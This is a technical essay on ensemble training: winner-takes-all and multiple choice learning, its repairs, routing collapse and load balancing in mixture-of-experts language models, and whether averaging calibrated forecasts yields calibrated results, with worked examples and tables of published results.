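Suppose an outcome is 1 in 70 per cent of cases and 0 in the rest, and nothing in the input distinguishes the two. Two members start by putting the probability of a 1 at 60 and 40 per cent. The first has the lower loss whenever the outcome is 1, so it learns only from those cases and its forecast rises to 100 per cent. The second learns only from the 0s, and its forecast falls to 0 per cent. The winner-takes-all loss is then zero, because one of the two members is always exactly right.

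If trained independently, both members would have forecast 70 per cent. The plain average of 100 and 0 is 50 per cent, which is what a forecaster who knew nothing would report. Its expected log loss is 0.69, compared with 0.61 for a forecast of 70 per cent. Either member alone would be much worse, since both are certain and even the one that forecasts 100 per cent is wrong in 30 per cent of cases.

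Each member has still learned the outcome given that it wins. The first member wins only when the outcome is 1, so its forecast of 100 per cent is right in those cases. The forecasts don't show how often each member wins. Weighting each forecast by its member's chance of winning gives 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 0 = 70 per cent, the correct forecast. The same weighting works for any number of members if the chances are right.

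### Five specialists on CIFAR-10

Kimin Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2017), in *Confident Multiple Choice Learning*, trained five small image classifiers in this way on CIFAR-10. The members divided the ten classes among themselves:

| Member | Accuracy on the classes it learned |
|---|---|
| 1 | birds 99.9% |
| 2 | dogs 97.0%, trucks 97.4% |
| 3 | aeroplanes 93.6%, cars 96.1%, cats 95.6% |
| 4 | deer 97.5%, ships 97.2% |
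| 5 | frogs 97.7%, horses 97.2% |

Every member had 0 per cent accuracy on the classes not listed for it. By comparison, independently trained members each recognised about 75 per cent of the birds and did reasonably well on the other classes.

The first member's 99.9 per cent on birds is weak evidence of skill. Its results are almost the same as those of a member that called every picture a bird, which would get 100 per cent on birds and 0 per cent on the other nine classes. The second member only has to tell dogs from trucks, which is far easier than telling dogs from cats.

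The members were also confident about pictures from classes they had never learned, so averaging their probabilities combines up to five confident answers, of which at most one is usually right. Choosing among five equally confident answers at random would give an error of about 80 per cent. The averaged forecast had an error of 60.40 per cent, compared with 15.34 per cent for independent training. With ten members, the error of the averaged forecast rose to 76.88 per cent, while the best-guess error fell to 0.00 per cent. Ten members that each always named a different class would also have a best-guess error of zero.

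### Pushing the losers towards uniform forecasts

Kimin Lee and colleagues repaired the loss by training the losing members too. The winner trains on the correct label as before, while the losers train towards a uniform forecast, which here means 10 per cent for each class. A member that specialises in birds should then give a confident forecast for a bird but a roughly uniform one for a truck.

They made two more changes. The members share a random part of their early features, and the losers train on random labels instead of the uniform target. Random labels have the same effect on average but take less computation. The table shows how much each step contributed.

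| Training | Best-guess error | Error of the averaged forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10.65% | 15.34% |
| Winner-takes-all | 4.40% | 60.40% |
| Repaired loss | 4.49% | 15.65% |
| Repaired loss, shared features | 5.12% | 14.83% |
| Repaired loss, shared features, random labels | 3.32% | 14.78% |

The repaired loss removed nearly all of the damage, but by itself it did not beat independent training. Sharing features provided most of the remaining improvement, and it also helps members that train independently. When both methods shared features in ensembles of ten ResNet-20s, the repaired loss still had 6.11 per cent lower error, in relative terms, than independent training.

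The best reported result is a 14.05 per cent relative reduction in error for five ResNet-20s on CIFAR-10, from 10.18 per cent with independent training to 8.75 per cent. On the same dataset, the relative reduction was 4.63 per cent for a VGG network and 5.77 per cent for GoogLeNet. On pictures of house numbers, it ranged from 4.39 to 6.60 per cent.

For each kind of these larger networks, Kimin Lee and colleagues let two, three or four of the five members count as winners on each example, rather than only the best one, and chose the number and the penalty strength that worked best. Independent training had no such settings to tune. The baseline was also fairly weak, perhaps because they did not add altered copies of the training photographs. Mehrtens and colleagues' five independently trained ResNet-20s had an error of only 6.4 per cent.

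Training several of the best members on each example is effective even without the penalty. With the five small classifiers, training only the best member gave an error of 60.40 per cent, training the best two gave 20.66 per cent, and training the best four gave 15.65 per cent. Training all five is the same as training them independently.

The fix improves the average forecast's choice of label more than its probability. At a penalty strength of 1, the first member in the 70 per cent example trains towards 100 per cent when it wins and towards 50 per cent when it loses, so it settles at 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 50 = 85 per cent. The second settles at 35 per cent. Their average is 60 per cent, which gives the right label but is below the correct probability of 70 per cent.

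The effect is stronger with five members and ten classes. If the specialist gives the right class a probability of 99 per cent and each of the others gives it 10 per cent, the average is only 28 per cent. Each of the other classes averages about 8 per cent, so the ensemble still picks the right label. But a typical confidence of 28 per cent is too low for an ensemble that is right about 85 per cent of the time.

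The repaired loss also makes individual members less overconfident on inputs unlike their training data. Members trained with this loss on CIFAR-10 alone made low-confidence predictions for pictures of house numbers, whereas ordinary winner-takes-all members made high-confidence ones.

### A learned score for each member

Another repair keeps the specialists unchanged and estimates how often each one wins. *Versatile Multiple Choice Learning and Its Application to Vision Computing* (2019) did this for classifiers, with an extra network that learns how much confidence to place in each member. *Resilient Multiple Choice Learning* (Letzelter, Fontaine and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea to predicting numbers. Its network gives each guess a score, which is the estimated probability that the guess will be the closest. The scores are trained with log loss, using a target of 1 for a win and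 0 for a loss, so the training rewards accurate estimates of each member's chance of winning.

If the scores are accurate, the score-weighted sum of the guesses equals the expected outcome. In the 70 per cent example, the scores would be 70 and 30 per cent. The scores would hold all the useful information, because the members would output 100 and 0 per cent whatever the true probability was.

Letzelter and colleagues prefer to keep the guesses separate. If one sound comes from the left and another from the right, an average would point straight ahead, where there is nothing. They tested the method with five guesses on locating up to three simultaneous sounds. The table gives two errors, both in degrees. The first is the distance from each sound to the nearest guess. The second is how far the predicted probability would have to move to match the true positions, so it takes all the guesses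 into account.

| Training | Nearest guess, one sound | Nearest guess, up to three | All guesses, one sound | All guesses, up to three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1.24 | 28.82 | 4.05 | 34.34 |
| Winner-takes-all | 3.56 | 10.44 | 48.22 | 41.83 |
| Winner-takes-all with scores | 3.85 | 11.29 | 7.04 | 20.76 |

Without scores, all five guesses count equally, so most of the predicted probability is in the wrong place when there is only one sound. The scores correct this and make the nearest guess only slightly worse. They improve the combined distribution but hardly change the individual guesses. Independent training did better on both measures when there was only one sound, so the benefit also depends on having several right answers.

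### From guesses to a probability density

A few scored guesses still don't give a probability for outcomes between them, so nobody can compute the log score of such a forecast. *Winner-takes-all learners are geometry-aware conditional density estimators* (Letzelter, Perera and colleagues, 2024) provides a way to estimate these probabilities.

Under squared loss, each member's best guess is the average outcome among the cases it wins. If an outcome is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10, two members can settle on guesses of 2.5 and 7.5, with the first winning below 5 and the second above it. The new method spreads each member's score over the region where it would win, usually with more density near its guess. Spreading these two members' scores evenly gives the true density. Adding members makes the regions smaller, and Letzelter and colleagues prove that the estimate then converges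 to the true distribution, provided that training finds the best guesses and scores.

They compared the method, using five guesses, with published results for independently trained ensembles on ten standard regression datasets. The method's log loss was lower on three datasets, including a large one on proteins (2.42 against 2.83), and higher on the other seven, although some of those differences were small. This is a respectable result, since the members never train on the log loss, but it does not make winner-takes-all the better default.

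Here too the benefit is in the members' combined output, which is now a full probability distribution. The members' disagreement measures how widely outcomes vary for a given input. It does not indicate whether the network has seen similar inputs before, and Letzelter and colleagues acknowledge that they have no evidence that the method can detect unfamiliar ones.

### Members that never win

All of these repairs assume that each member wins sometimes. Suppose that a target is 3 half the time and 7 the other half, and that two members start at 4 and 20. The first is closer to both targets, so it wins every time and settles at 5. The second never wins, so it never learns. The average loss stays at 4, although guesses of 3 and 7 would bring it to zero. One expert can take over a mixture in a similar way, but the losing experts there still get at least a weak training signal. If the members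 share some layers, the loser's output may drift as those layers change, but the loss doesn't move it towards a useful guess.

One remedy is to let the losers learn a little from every example. Perera, Letzelter and colleagues (2024) object in *Annealed Multiple Choice Learning* that this pulls every member towards the overall mean. If losers learn at a tenth of the winner's strength, the best positions in this example move from 3 and 7 to about 3.4 and 6.6.

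They start with a soft competition and gradually make it stricter. Member i's weight on an example is

exp(−L_i/T) / Σ exp(−L_j/T),

where L_i is its loss and T is a temperature that falls during training. When the target is 7, the members at 4 and 20 have squared losses of 9 and 169. At T = 100, the distant member gets 17 per cent of the weight, which is enough to bring it closer. At T = 1, it gets practically none.

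At high temperatures, both members move to the mean, 5. They separate only once T falls below 8, which is twice the variance of the outcomes in this example, and then move towards 3 and 7. Perera and colleagues tested the method with 49 members and outcomes in three clusters. Ordinary winner-takes-all training left some members unused, while annealing used them better and had a lower best-guess loss. The method's direct benefit is a better set of guesses, but it needs slow cooling, and Perera and colleagues only conjecture that slow cooling will keep the members in the best arrangement.

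### Annealed training for recommendations

*COMPOTE* (Castres Saint Martin, Calauzènes and colleagues, 2026) adapted annealing to predict which product a customer will review next. The ensemble members are separate output heads on one shared network. With the log loss used there, changing the temperature moves training between several ways of giving credit. At a very high temperature, all the heads have equal weight, as in independent training. At T = 1, each head's weight is its responsibility, and the loss equals that of joint training with averaged probabilities, up to a constant. As T approaches zero, the loss becomes winner-takes-all.

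Castres Saint Martin and colleagues prove that, in the best winner-takes-all arrangement, the heads divide the products among themselves. Each head gives the true probabilities for its own products, rescaled to add up to 1. The heads also win as close to equally often as the products allow.

Suppose four products have probabilities of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent. One of two heads takes the first and last products and gives them 80 and 20 per cent. The other takes the middle two and gives them 60 and 40 per cent. The method ranks each product by the highest probability either head gives it, so the four products score 80, 60, 40 and 20 per cent. The order is right, but every figure is twice the true probability. Because the heads win equally often, the plain average of their forecasts would equal the true probabilities.

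The ranking can fail when a few outcomes are very likely. In the 70 per cent example, each member gives 100 per cent to a different outcome, so the two outcomes tie. This should matter less in a catalogue of about 25,000 products, where few products have a large probability, but it is a reason not to use too many heads.

Castres Saint Martin and colleagues compared their method with three others that used the same shared network and a similar number of parameters. The table shows how often the next product was among the top five recommendations.

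| Method | Musical instruments | Industrial and scientific | Video games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several annealed heads | 3.75% | 2.84% | 6.06% |
| One larger head | 3.63% | 2.55% | 5.73% |
| Several heads, all trained on every example | 3.54% | 2.42% | 5.74% |
| Several heads, with a gate that picks one | 3.57% | 2.40% | 5.74% |

The annealed heads did best in every category. But the third method's heads became practically identical, so the comparison does not show that annealing beats an ensemble of separate networks.

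In a further test, someone who already knew the next product chose the head. On video games, this almost doubled a standard measure of ranking quality, from 4.01 to 7.78. The increase shows that the heads differ, but a real system could gain far less. The three heads divided the catalogue in nearly the same way for every customer and each won about a third of the time, so knowing which head won reveals roughly which third of the catalogue contains the next product. The combined ranking is the useful result, since a single head puts over 90 per cent of its probability on its own part of the catalogue.

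*Speed is Confidence* (2026) trains four heads with a winner-takes-all rule but uses only one afterwards, aiming for the accuracy of an ensemble while running a single model. This would work poorly for the CIFAR-10 specialists, because the user might be left with the member that recognized only birds. Here, though, the model refines its answer over several steps, and training copies part of the winner's working state to all the heads after each step. The other heads can therefore follow different routes to an answer while still building on the winner's progress.

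## Competition for tokens inside large language models

Many large language models contain mixtures of experts, mainly to save computation. Command A+, which Cohere released in 2026, has 218 billion parameters but uses 25 billion of them for each token. The experts compete for the tokens the model reads, and each expert learns only from the tokens it receives.

### How a sparse expert layer works

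A language model represents each token as a long vector, and each of its layers adds something to that vector. In a sparse expert layer, the gate is called the router. It scores every expert and turns the scores into weights, as in earlier mixtures, but only the K experts with the highest weights run. The layer then adds

Σ g_i(x) E_i(x), summed over the K chosen experts,

to the token's vector x, where g_i is an expert's weight and E_i(x) is its output. Suppose that four experts have weights of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, and that K is 2. If the first expert outputs (2, 0) and the second outputs (0, 1), the layer adds 0.5 × (2, 0) + 0.3 × (0, 1) = (1, 0.3). Some models first rescale the chosen weights so that they add up to 1.

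The model's loss is the log loss of its next-token prediction, made after the last layer. In the example, the first two experts learn from this loss in proportion to their weights, and the other two learn nothing from this token. All the experts share one loss, as in joint training. The router sets the weights before the outcome is known, whereas responsibility in the 1991 mixture depends on the outcome.

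Because an expert here outputs a vector for later layers rather than a probability, we can't score it with a proper scoring rule or ask whether it is calibrated. It also has no loss of its own, so the earlier definition of diversity does not apply. These layers can show whether competition makes components usefully different, but they provide no direct evidence about honest forecasts.

### Routing collapse

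Without any control, an early lead can grow much as it does in a 1991 mixture. Experts with slightly higher weights receive more tokens, so they train more, become more useful and gain still more weight. The losing experts in a 1991 mixture still got a weak training signal from every example, whereas an expert in a large language model that receives no tokens stops learning from the model's predictions altogether. This takeover, known as routing collapse, also wastes hardware, because large models spread their experts over many processors and all of them have to wait for the one with the busiest expert.

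In *Rethinking MoE Load Balancing as Feedback Control*, Hou and Yurtsever (2026) measured the imbalance in a model with 64 experts per layer, eight of them active for each token. They trained it on books and then on computer code. Without balancing, the busiest expert in a layer received about seven times an equal share of tokens, close to the maximum possible of eight times. About 45 per cent of the experts received less than a quarter of an equal share, including 16 per cent that received almost nothing.

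### Two ways to even out the load

The older remedy adds a balancing loss to the model's main loss:

α × N × Σ f_i P_i,

where N is the number of experts, f_i is the share of token assignments that go to expert i, P_i is the router's average weight for that expert, and α sets the strength. The table gives N Σ f_i P_i for three routers that each send every token to one of four experts. The text contains equal amounts of code, maths, English and Chinese.

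| Router | Shares of tokens | Average weights | N Σ f_i P_i |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favours one expert | 70, 10, 10, 10% | 0.55, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15 | 1.72 |
| Spreads tokens at random | 25% each | 0.25 each | 1 |
| Sends each kind of text to its own expert | 25% each | 0.25 each | 1 |

The shares come from counting, so training can't differentiate them and can only adjust the weights. For the first router, raising the favoured expert's average weight increases the sum at a rate of 4 × 0.7 = 2.8, compared with 0.4 for each of the others, so training shifts weight away from the favoured expert. When the shares are equal, all the rates are 1 and the loss no longer shifts weight between experts.

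The last two routers have the same loss, even though one divides the text by subject and the other ignores its content. The formula doesn't include the experts' outputs, so four identical experts could be perfectly balanced.

The balancing loss and the main loss adjust the same router weights. The balancing loss changes those weights only when experts are used unevenly, so if an uneven split of tokens lowers the main loss, some imbalance has to remain.

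*Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) removes this conflict by giving each expert a bias, which starts at zero. After every training step, the method raises an expert's bias by a small fixed amount, such as 0.001, if the expert received too few tokens, and lowers it by the same amount if it received too many. The router adds the bias only when choosing experts, and uses the original weights to combine their outputs.

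Suppose a token gives expert A a weight of 0.40 and expert B a weight of 0.38. If A has received too many tokens and B too few for 15 steps, the bias lowers A's score to 0.385 and raises B's to 0.395, so the token goes to B. A token that gave A 0.70 and B 0.10 would still go to A. The bias changes close decisions first, and an expert that receives no tokens has its score raised slightly at every step until it receives some.

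Hou and Yurtsever compared both remedies with their own version of the bias, which corrects larger imbalances more strongly. Perplexity in the table is the exponential of the average log loss, so a perplexity of 3.3 corresponds to a typical probability of 1 in 3.3 for the correct token.

| Balancing | Busiest expert's load, relative to fair share | Experts below a quarter of fair share | Perplexity |
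|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1 times | 45% | 3.30 |
| Balancing loss | 2.3 times | 0.2% | 3.29 |
| Bias, fixed steps | 1.8 times | 0% | 3.31 |
| Bias, proportional steps | 1.4 times | 0% | 3.30 |

In this experiment, using the experts evenly helped the hardware but did not improve the predictions, which were no worse when nearly half of the experts were almost idle. The result without balancing comes from a single run, and all the models were trained on only about a billion tokens, so wasted capacity might matter more in a full-length run.

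### Whether balance makes experts different

Researchers use "specialisation" to mean that experts receive similar numbers of tokens, that they receive different kinds of text, or that they do different things with what they receive. These need not occur together. For example, an expert that receives French and one that receives code could perform the same calculation. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) similarly distinguishes the tokens that a router sends to an expert from the tokens that the expert's output makes more likely.

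Hou and Yurtsever directly measured whether experts receive different inputs. They ran equal amounts of text from seven domains, including web pages, mathematics and code, through versions of OLMoE, an open model with 64 experts per layer, and calculated the mutual information between a token's domain and its chosen expert. This is zero if every domain uses the experts in the same proportions, and reaches its maximum of ln 7, or about 1.95, if each expert receives text from only one domain. The released model scored 0.141, about 7 per cent of the maximum, but shuffling the domain labels reduced this to 0.0007, so the difference between domains is real.

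They continued training the model on code alone, with different kinds of balancing:

| Balancing | Busiest expert's load on code, relative to fair share | Information about the domain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8 times | 0.137 |
| Balancing loss, α = 0.01 | 5.3 times | 0.110 |
| Bias, fixed steps | 1.5 times | 0.074 |
| Bias, proportional steps | 1.1 times | 0.074 |

Here, when the experts were used more evenly, their inputs differed less. This makes sense, because balancing a stream of pure code means spreading code over all the experts. The balancing loss kept more information than the bias at this setting, but it balanced the load far less. When Hou and Yurtsever raised α to 0.4, the load was still less even than with the bias, and the experts' inputs were less distinct. They conclude that the bias balances the load with less loss of information.

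Much of that cost is also reversible. When they removed the bias after training, leaving the router's choices unadjusted, the information rose from 0.074 to about 0.11 and perplexity improved slightly, falling from 2.19 to 2.17 on code and from about 7.4 to 7.2 on the model's earlier training mixture.

On mixed text, the information was almost the same with the bias (0.145) as without any balancing (0.146), even though the bias made the load much more even. So balancing can preserve differences between the experts' inputs, but it did not create them in these experiments.

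### Balancing over a small batch or the whole batch

The effect of load balancing depends heavily on how much text the model has to balance over. Training software divides each batch among many processors, and the usual balancing loss applies separately to each part. A part may contain only a few passages, often from the same domain. Suppose one part contains only code, and the router that separates the four kinds of text gives the code expert a weight of 0.85. That expert receives every token, so N Σ f_i P_i is 4 × 1 × 0.85 = 3.4. For the random router, it is still 1. Balancing within each part therefore penalises a sensible division of the text that balancing over the whole batch would not.

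In *Demons in the Detail*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this with models of three sizes. They counted expert use over either 4 to 16 passages or the whole batch of at least 512 (approximately, for the largest model). The maths scores are for GSM8K, which contains school-level word problems.

| Total parameters | Training tokens | Perplexity, small batch | Perplexity, whole batch | Maths score, small batch | Maths score, whole batch |
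|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 billion | 120 billion | 8.17 | 8.04 | 13.6% | 15.3% |
| 3.4 billion | 400 billion | 7.35 | 7.20 | 21.3% | 25.4% |
| 15 billion | 400 billion | 5.78 | 5.60 | 48.1% | 54.3% |
| 43 billion | 120 billion | 5.86 | 5.78 | 42.1% | 46.3% |

Balancing over the whole batch also made the experts' inputs more distinct. With small-batch balancing, no expert handled more than 15 per cent of the code or maths tokens. With whole-batch balancing, many handled more than 20 per cent of the maths tokens, and several kinds of Chinese text went to similar experts.

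A larger batch also gives a less noisy count, which could have explained the improvement. To test this, Qiu and colleagues balanced over a small random sample of tokens from the whole batch. Perplexity was 8.041, almost the same as with the whole batch (8.038) and well below the small-batch figure (8.167), so the variety of text matters more than the number of tokens. Weakening the small-batch loss helped less, reaching 8.154 at best.

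In the longer run of the smallest model, switching to whole-batch balancing after a tenth of training lowered perplexity from 7.38 to 7.28, but using it from the start lowered it further, to 7.20. This may be because routing seems to settle early in training. Whole-batch balancing slowed training of the largest model by 5.8 per cent, mostly because the load was less even from moment to moment. Adding a very weak small-batch loss reduced the slowdown to 2.6 per cent with little effect on perplexity.

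This is the best evidence that any of the three kinds of specialisation improves a model's predictions, and it concerns specialisation in different inputs. It comes from the method's own developers, but the improvement appears at all three sizes and the random-sample control is convincing. It still doesn't prove that specialisation caused the improvement, because a less restricted router might also make better choices in other ways. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they judged specialisation mainly by how often the router sent tokens from each domain to each expert.

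### Methods that push experts apart

Because balancing does not depend on the experts' outputs, some researchers also train experts to differ, for example with an orthogonality loss, which penalises experts whose output vectors point in similar directions for the same token. Zhang (2026), in *E = T·H/(O+B)*, cites a NeurIPS 2025 paper that claims a relative improvement of 23.79 per cent from such a loss. Zhang's own tests, on a small language dataset, add little evidence. Perplexity varied between about 33,000 and 38,000 with no clear trend as the strength of the loss changed, and the models predicted no better than random guessing among more than 33,000 tokens.

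An orthogonality loss could also reward differences that don't change the experts' combined output. Suppose two experts with equal weights both output (1, 0). If their outputs change to (1, 1) and (1, −1), they become perpendicular, but their sum is still (2, 0). This is a vector form of learner collusion. It is harder to sustain when each expert is combined with different experts on different tokens, because the offsets then no longer cancel.

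*GatePro* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) uses local competition instead. The router stores one vector for each expert, and experts with similar vectors tend to receive similar tokens. For each expert, GatePro finds the other expert with the most similar vector. For every token, it then lowers the score of the lower-scoring expert in each pair, so that the two should rarely process the same token. The paper gives a typical penalty of 0.0001, which could only decide near-ties, but it also describes the penalty as strong enough to eliminate the losing expert. One of these statements is probably a mistake.

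The reported gains are small but fairly consistent. For a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 1.2 trillion tokens, scores rose from 30.6 to 31.6 per cent on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and from 64.7 to 65.5 per cent on GSM8K. On OLMoE, the average over five tests rose from 61.8 to 62.5 per cent. These are the developers' own results, without margins of error. Zheng and colleagues measured similarity between the router's vectors, not the experts' outputs, so they have not shown that the experts perform different functions.

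In *Hierarchical Mixture-of-Experts with Two-Stage Optimization*, Molodtsov, Miasnikov and Beznosikov (2026) warn that forcing equal use across groups of experts can make the groups redundant. Their method balances the groups but rewards the router for concentrating its weight on fewer experts for each token. They claim 5.6 per cent lower perplexity than OLMoE and 40 per cent better balance. Like GatePro, the method acts on the router, so it would only indirectly lead experts to learn different functions.

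### Whether the experts have different functions

To find out what an expert contributes, researchers can remove it and see which predictions get worse. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026) removed active experts from OLMoE one layer at a time. In the early and middle layers they tested, removing seven of a token's eight experts raised the average log loss by less than 0.083. Doing the same in the last layer raised it by 0.431.

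This suggests a lot of redundancy but doesn't prove that the experts are duplicates. Each layer only adds to a vector that already contains the earlier layers' results, and the early layers may add little. Removing one expert moved the vector about 41 times as far in the last layer as in the first.

Engmann and colleagues also tested whether usage statistics identify the important experts. In three models, they compared the effects of removing the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked active experts on each statistic. None of the four statistics, including how often the router used an expert, reliably predicted which removal would do more harm.

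In *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026) looked for functions in Command A+. They used routing patterns to choose six groups of 16 experts, each apparently associated with a language or skill, and recorded their predictions before removing any group. The table shows how much each removal raised the log loss. A group's effect on its own language or skill had to exceed a threshold based on removing 16 random experts.

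| Group | Increase on its own subject | Random-removal threshold | Largest increase on another subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 | 0.64 | 0.43 (English) |
| Spanish | 1.29 | 0.58 | 0.43 (Arabic) |
| Chinese | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.37 (English) |
| Code | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.17 (maths) |
| Maths | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.08 (general) |
| General reasoning | 0.10 | 0.19 | not reported |

For a group to count as a separate module, removing it also had to harm its own subject at least three times as much as any other. The Arabic, Spanish and maths groups met this threshold on the raw figures, but only the Arabic group did once Salomone and colleagues allowed for sampling error. Removing it raised perplexity on Arabic from 8.2 to 49.

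The pass mark is strict, and Spanish and code fell almost exactly on it. Removing the code group harmed performance on code nearly three times as much as on maths, so "partly specialised" seems a fairer description than "not specialised". The result also depended on the measure. When Salomone and colleagues scored correct answers instead of log loss, removing the maths group lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on a maths test and 11 on a general test, although the tests had only 25 and 80 questions respectively.

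There is some evidence that using the right experts improves answers. Xu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing but Not Thinking*, studied models that solve maths problems better when given them as text than as pictures of the same text. They identified experts that the router used much more often for maths than for general text, and raised those experts' scores when the model processed a picture. They report that this improved results on complex visual problems by up to 3.17 per cent. But the intervention makes more use of existing differences between experts rather than increasing them. None of these experiments both increased the differences in function, as confirmed by removing experts, and showed that this improved the model's predictions.

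## Whether calibrated members make a calibrated average

Shared credit often makes the members' own probabilities less reliable, but an aggregate forecast can be calibrated even when its members are not. The average of several honest, calibrated forecasts is usually too cautious, and some overconfidence in the members can improve it.

### Two honest forecasters

Suppose an event happens half the time and two forecasters each receive a signal about it. Each signal is right 80 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. Each forecaster reports 80 per cent if her signal points to the event and 20 per cent if it doesn't.

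| Reports | How often | Average | How often the event then happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 80% | 34% | 80% | 94% |
| One 80%, one 20% | 32% | 50% | 50% |
| Both 20% | 34% | 20% | 6% |

When both signals point to the event, each multiplies the odds by four. Even odds become 16 to 1, a probability of 94 per cent, but the average of the two forecasts stays at 80. Neither forecaster has made a mistake, because when one of them reports 80 per cent, she doesn't know whether the other agrees. The other agrees in 68 per cent of those cases, and the event then happens 94 per cent of the time. When they disagree, it happens half the time. Overall, the event happens in 80 per cent of the cases, as she reported.

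The right probability depends on how much evidence the forecasters share, which their reports do not show. When both report 80 per cent, the right probability is 80 per cent if one always copies the other, and 86 per cent if she copies in a random half of cases.

### Why averaging loses calibration

Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) showed in *Combining probability forecasts* that a weighted average of calibrated probability forecasts is never calibrated if at least two forecasts with nonzero weight differ. Such an average also lacks sharpness.

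A short proof uses the spread from the ambiguity decomposition. Let E stand for the average over all cases, and let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. When a calibrated member forecasts p, the event happens in a share p of those cases, so E[p·y] = E[p²]. If the members have fixed weights w_i and p̄ is their weighted average, then

E[p̄(y − p̄)] = Σ w_i E[p_i²] − E[p̄²] = the members' average spread.

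If p̄ were calibrated, the left side would be zero. But the spread is positive whenever the members differ, so p̄ can't be calibrated. The proof doesn't need independent signals, but it does need fixed weights, so it doesn't apply to a gate. It doesn't apply to averaged logits either, but averaging logits doesn't solve the problem, because it also gives 80 per cent when both forecasters report 80.

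Ranjan and Gneiting correct the average by passing it through a fitted curve, the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution. Two parameters, α and β, set the curve's shape. When both are 1, the average doesn't change. When both are 3, the curve turns 80 per cent into 94 and 20 per cent into 6, and leaves 50 per cent unchanged. This is almost exactly the correction the two forecasters' average needs.

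Unequal parameters matter when the event is rare, because an overly cautious average is too close to the event's overall frequency, not necessarily to 50 per cent. Suppose an event happens 10 per cent of the time and two forecasters with independent signals both report 30 per cent. The correct probability given both signals is about 62 per cent. A correction that only pushed forecasts away from 50 per cent would lower the 30 per cent average instead of raising it.

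*Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field, describes how to estimate the curve and the members' weights together by maximum likelihood. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) extends the method from yes-or-no events to whole probability distributions. But the plain average remains more common, according to *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025). Another remedy, from *Trimmed Opinion Pools and the Crowd's Calibration Problem*, is to drop the highest and lowest forecasts before averaging.

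### How much overconfidence an average can absorb

Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, give a formula for the loss of confidence. A correct forecast of p has an expected squared loss of p(1 − p). One can therefore measure overconfidence as a forecaster's actual squared loss minus the average of p(1 − p). The result is positive for overconfident forecasts, negative for underconfident ones and zero for calibrated ones. (It can also be zero if errors in different places cancel.) For an average of several members,

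overconfidence of the average = members' average overconfidence − 2 × spread.

The spread counts twice because averaging lowers the actual loss by the spread and raises the loss the forecasts imply, p(1 − p), by the same amount. In the two-signal example, the average has an actual loss of 0.131, but its forecasts imply a loss of 0.189. The difference is −0.058, or minus twice the spread of 0.029. Disagreement among the members therefore makes averaging worthwhile but also makes the average too cautious.

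Many neural networks are overconfident, so averaging their predictions often improves calibration. Rahaman and Thiery warn that this is not a general property of ensembles. They trained groups of 30 networks on small samples, such as 1,000 photographs from CIFAR-10, and found that averaging consistently reduced confidence, which improved calibration only when the individual networks were overconfident.

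Mixup, a common training technique, blends pairs of training images and their labels in the same proportion. It tends to make networks underconfident. Rahaman and Thiery used it on the full CIFAR-100 dataset with dropout, a method that gets varied predictions from one network by randomly switching off units. The calibration error was 4.9 percentage points for the individual predictions and 9.1 points for their average.

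Rahaman and Thiery recommend training the members separately, averaging their probabilities and only then correcting the average by temperature scaling. Temperature scaling raises each class's probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to sum to 1. The user chooses the temperature τ by minimising a proper score on labelled examples that no member trained on. Values below 1 make the forecast more confident. With τ = ½, for example, a two-class forecast of 80 per cent becomes 0.8²/(0.8² + 0.2²), or 94 per cent. They report that this step can halve the calibration error of standard ensembles when training data are scarce.

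### A limit on the accuracy of calibrated averages

In *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?*, Wu and Gales (2021) call a classifier globally top-label calibrated if its average confidence in the labels it chooses equals its overall accuracy. They show that if the members and their averaged prediction all meet this condition, the averaged prediction can be no more accurate than the members are on average.

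An ensemble's confidence in its chosen label is the average of the members' probabilities for that label. No member can give that label more probability than it gives its own first choice, so the ensemble cannot be more confident than its members are on average. If the members' confidence matches their accuracy, an ensemble that is more accurate than its average member has to be underconfident.

This is a weak form of calibration, but any classifier whose confidence matches its accuracy at every level also satisfies it, so the limit applies to stronger forms too. The limit applies over a whole dataset, and the ensemble can still beat its members within a particular range of confidence. It also restricts only the plain average, so a correction applied afterwards can raise the ensemble's confidence above that of its members.

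Calibrated members do make a calibrated average under a different definition, which requires only that a forecaster's average probability for each class match how often that class occurs. Both forecasters in the two-signal example meet this definition, and so does their average, since all three forecast 50 per cent overall. A forecaster who reported 50 per cent every time would also meet it, so this form of calibration is little use for deciding whether to trust a particular forecast.

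Wu and Gales tested several corrections on CIFAR-100 with ensembles of four kinds of network. The table gives calibration errors in percentage points.

| Network | Accuracy, one network | Accuracy, ensemble | Error, one network | Error, plain average | Error, scaled before averaging | Error, scaled after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 42.1% | 49.2% | 2.9 | 11.6 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| DenseNet-100 | 76.0% | 81.3% | 11.7 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
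| DenseNet-121 | 78.9% | 82.7% | 9.4 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Wide ResNet | 80.1% | 83.5% | 4.8 | 3.2 | 1.9 | 1.8 |

The LeNets were fairly well calibrated individually but badly calibrated as an ensemble. Even perfectly calibrated LeNets could not have had an average confidence above 42.1 per cent, at least 7 points below the ensemble's accuracy. The DenseNets were very overconfident, and averaging removed most of the calibration error.

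Scaling before averaging looks almost as good as scaling afterwards, but the temperatures that suited the ensemble left its members overconfident. The DenseNet-100 ensemble was 81.3 per cent accurate with a calibration error of 2.1 points, so its average confidence was at least 79.2 per cent. Its members must have been at least that confident on average, although they were right only 76.0 per cent of the time. When Wu and Gales instead chose temperatures to calibrate the members, the average was underconfident.

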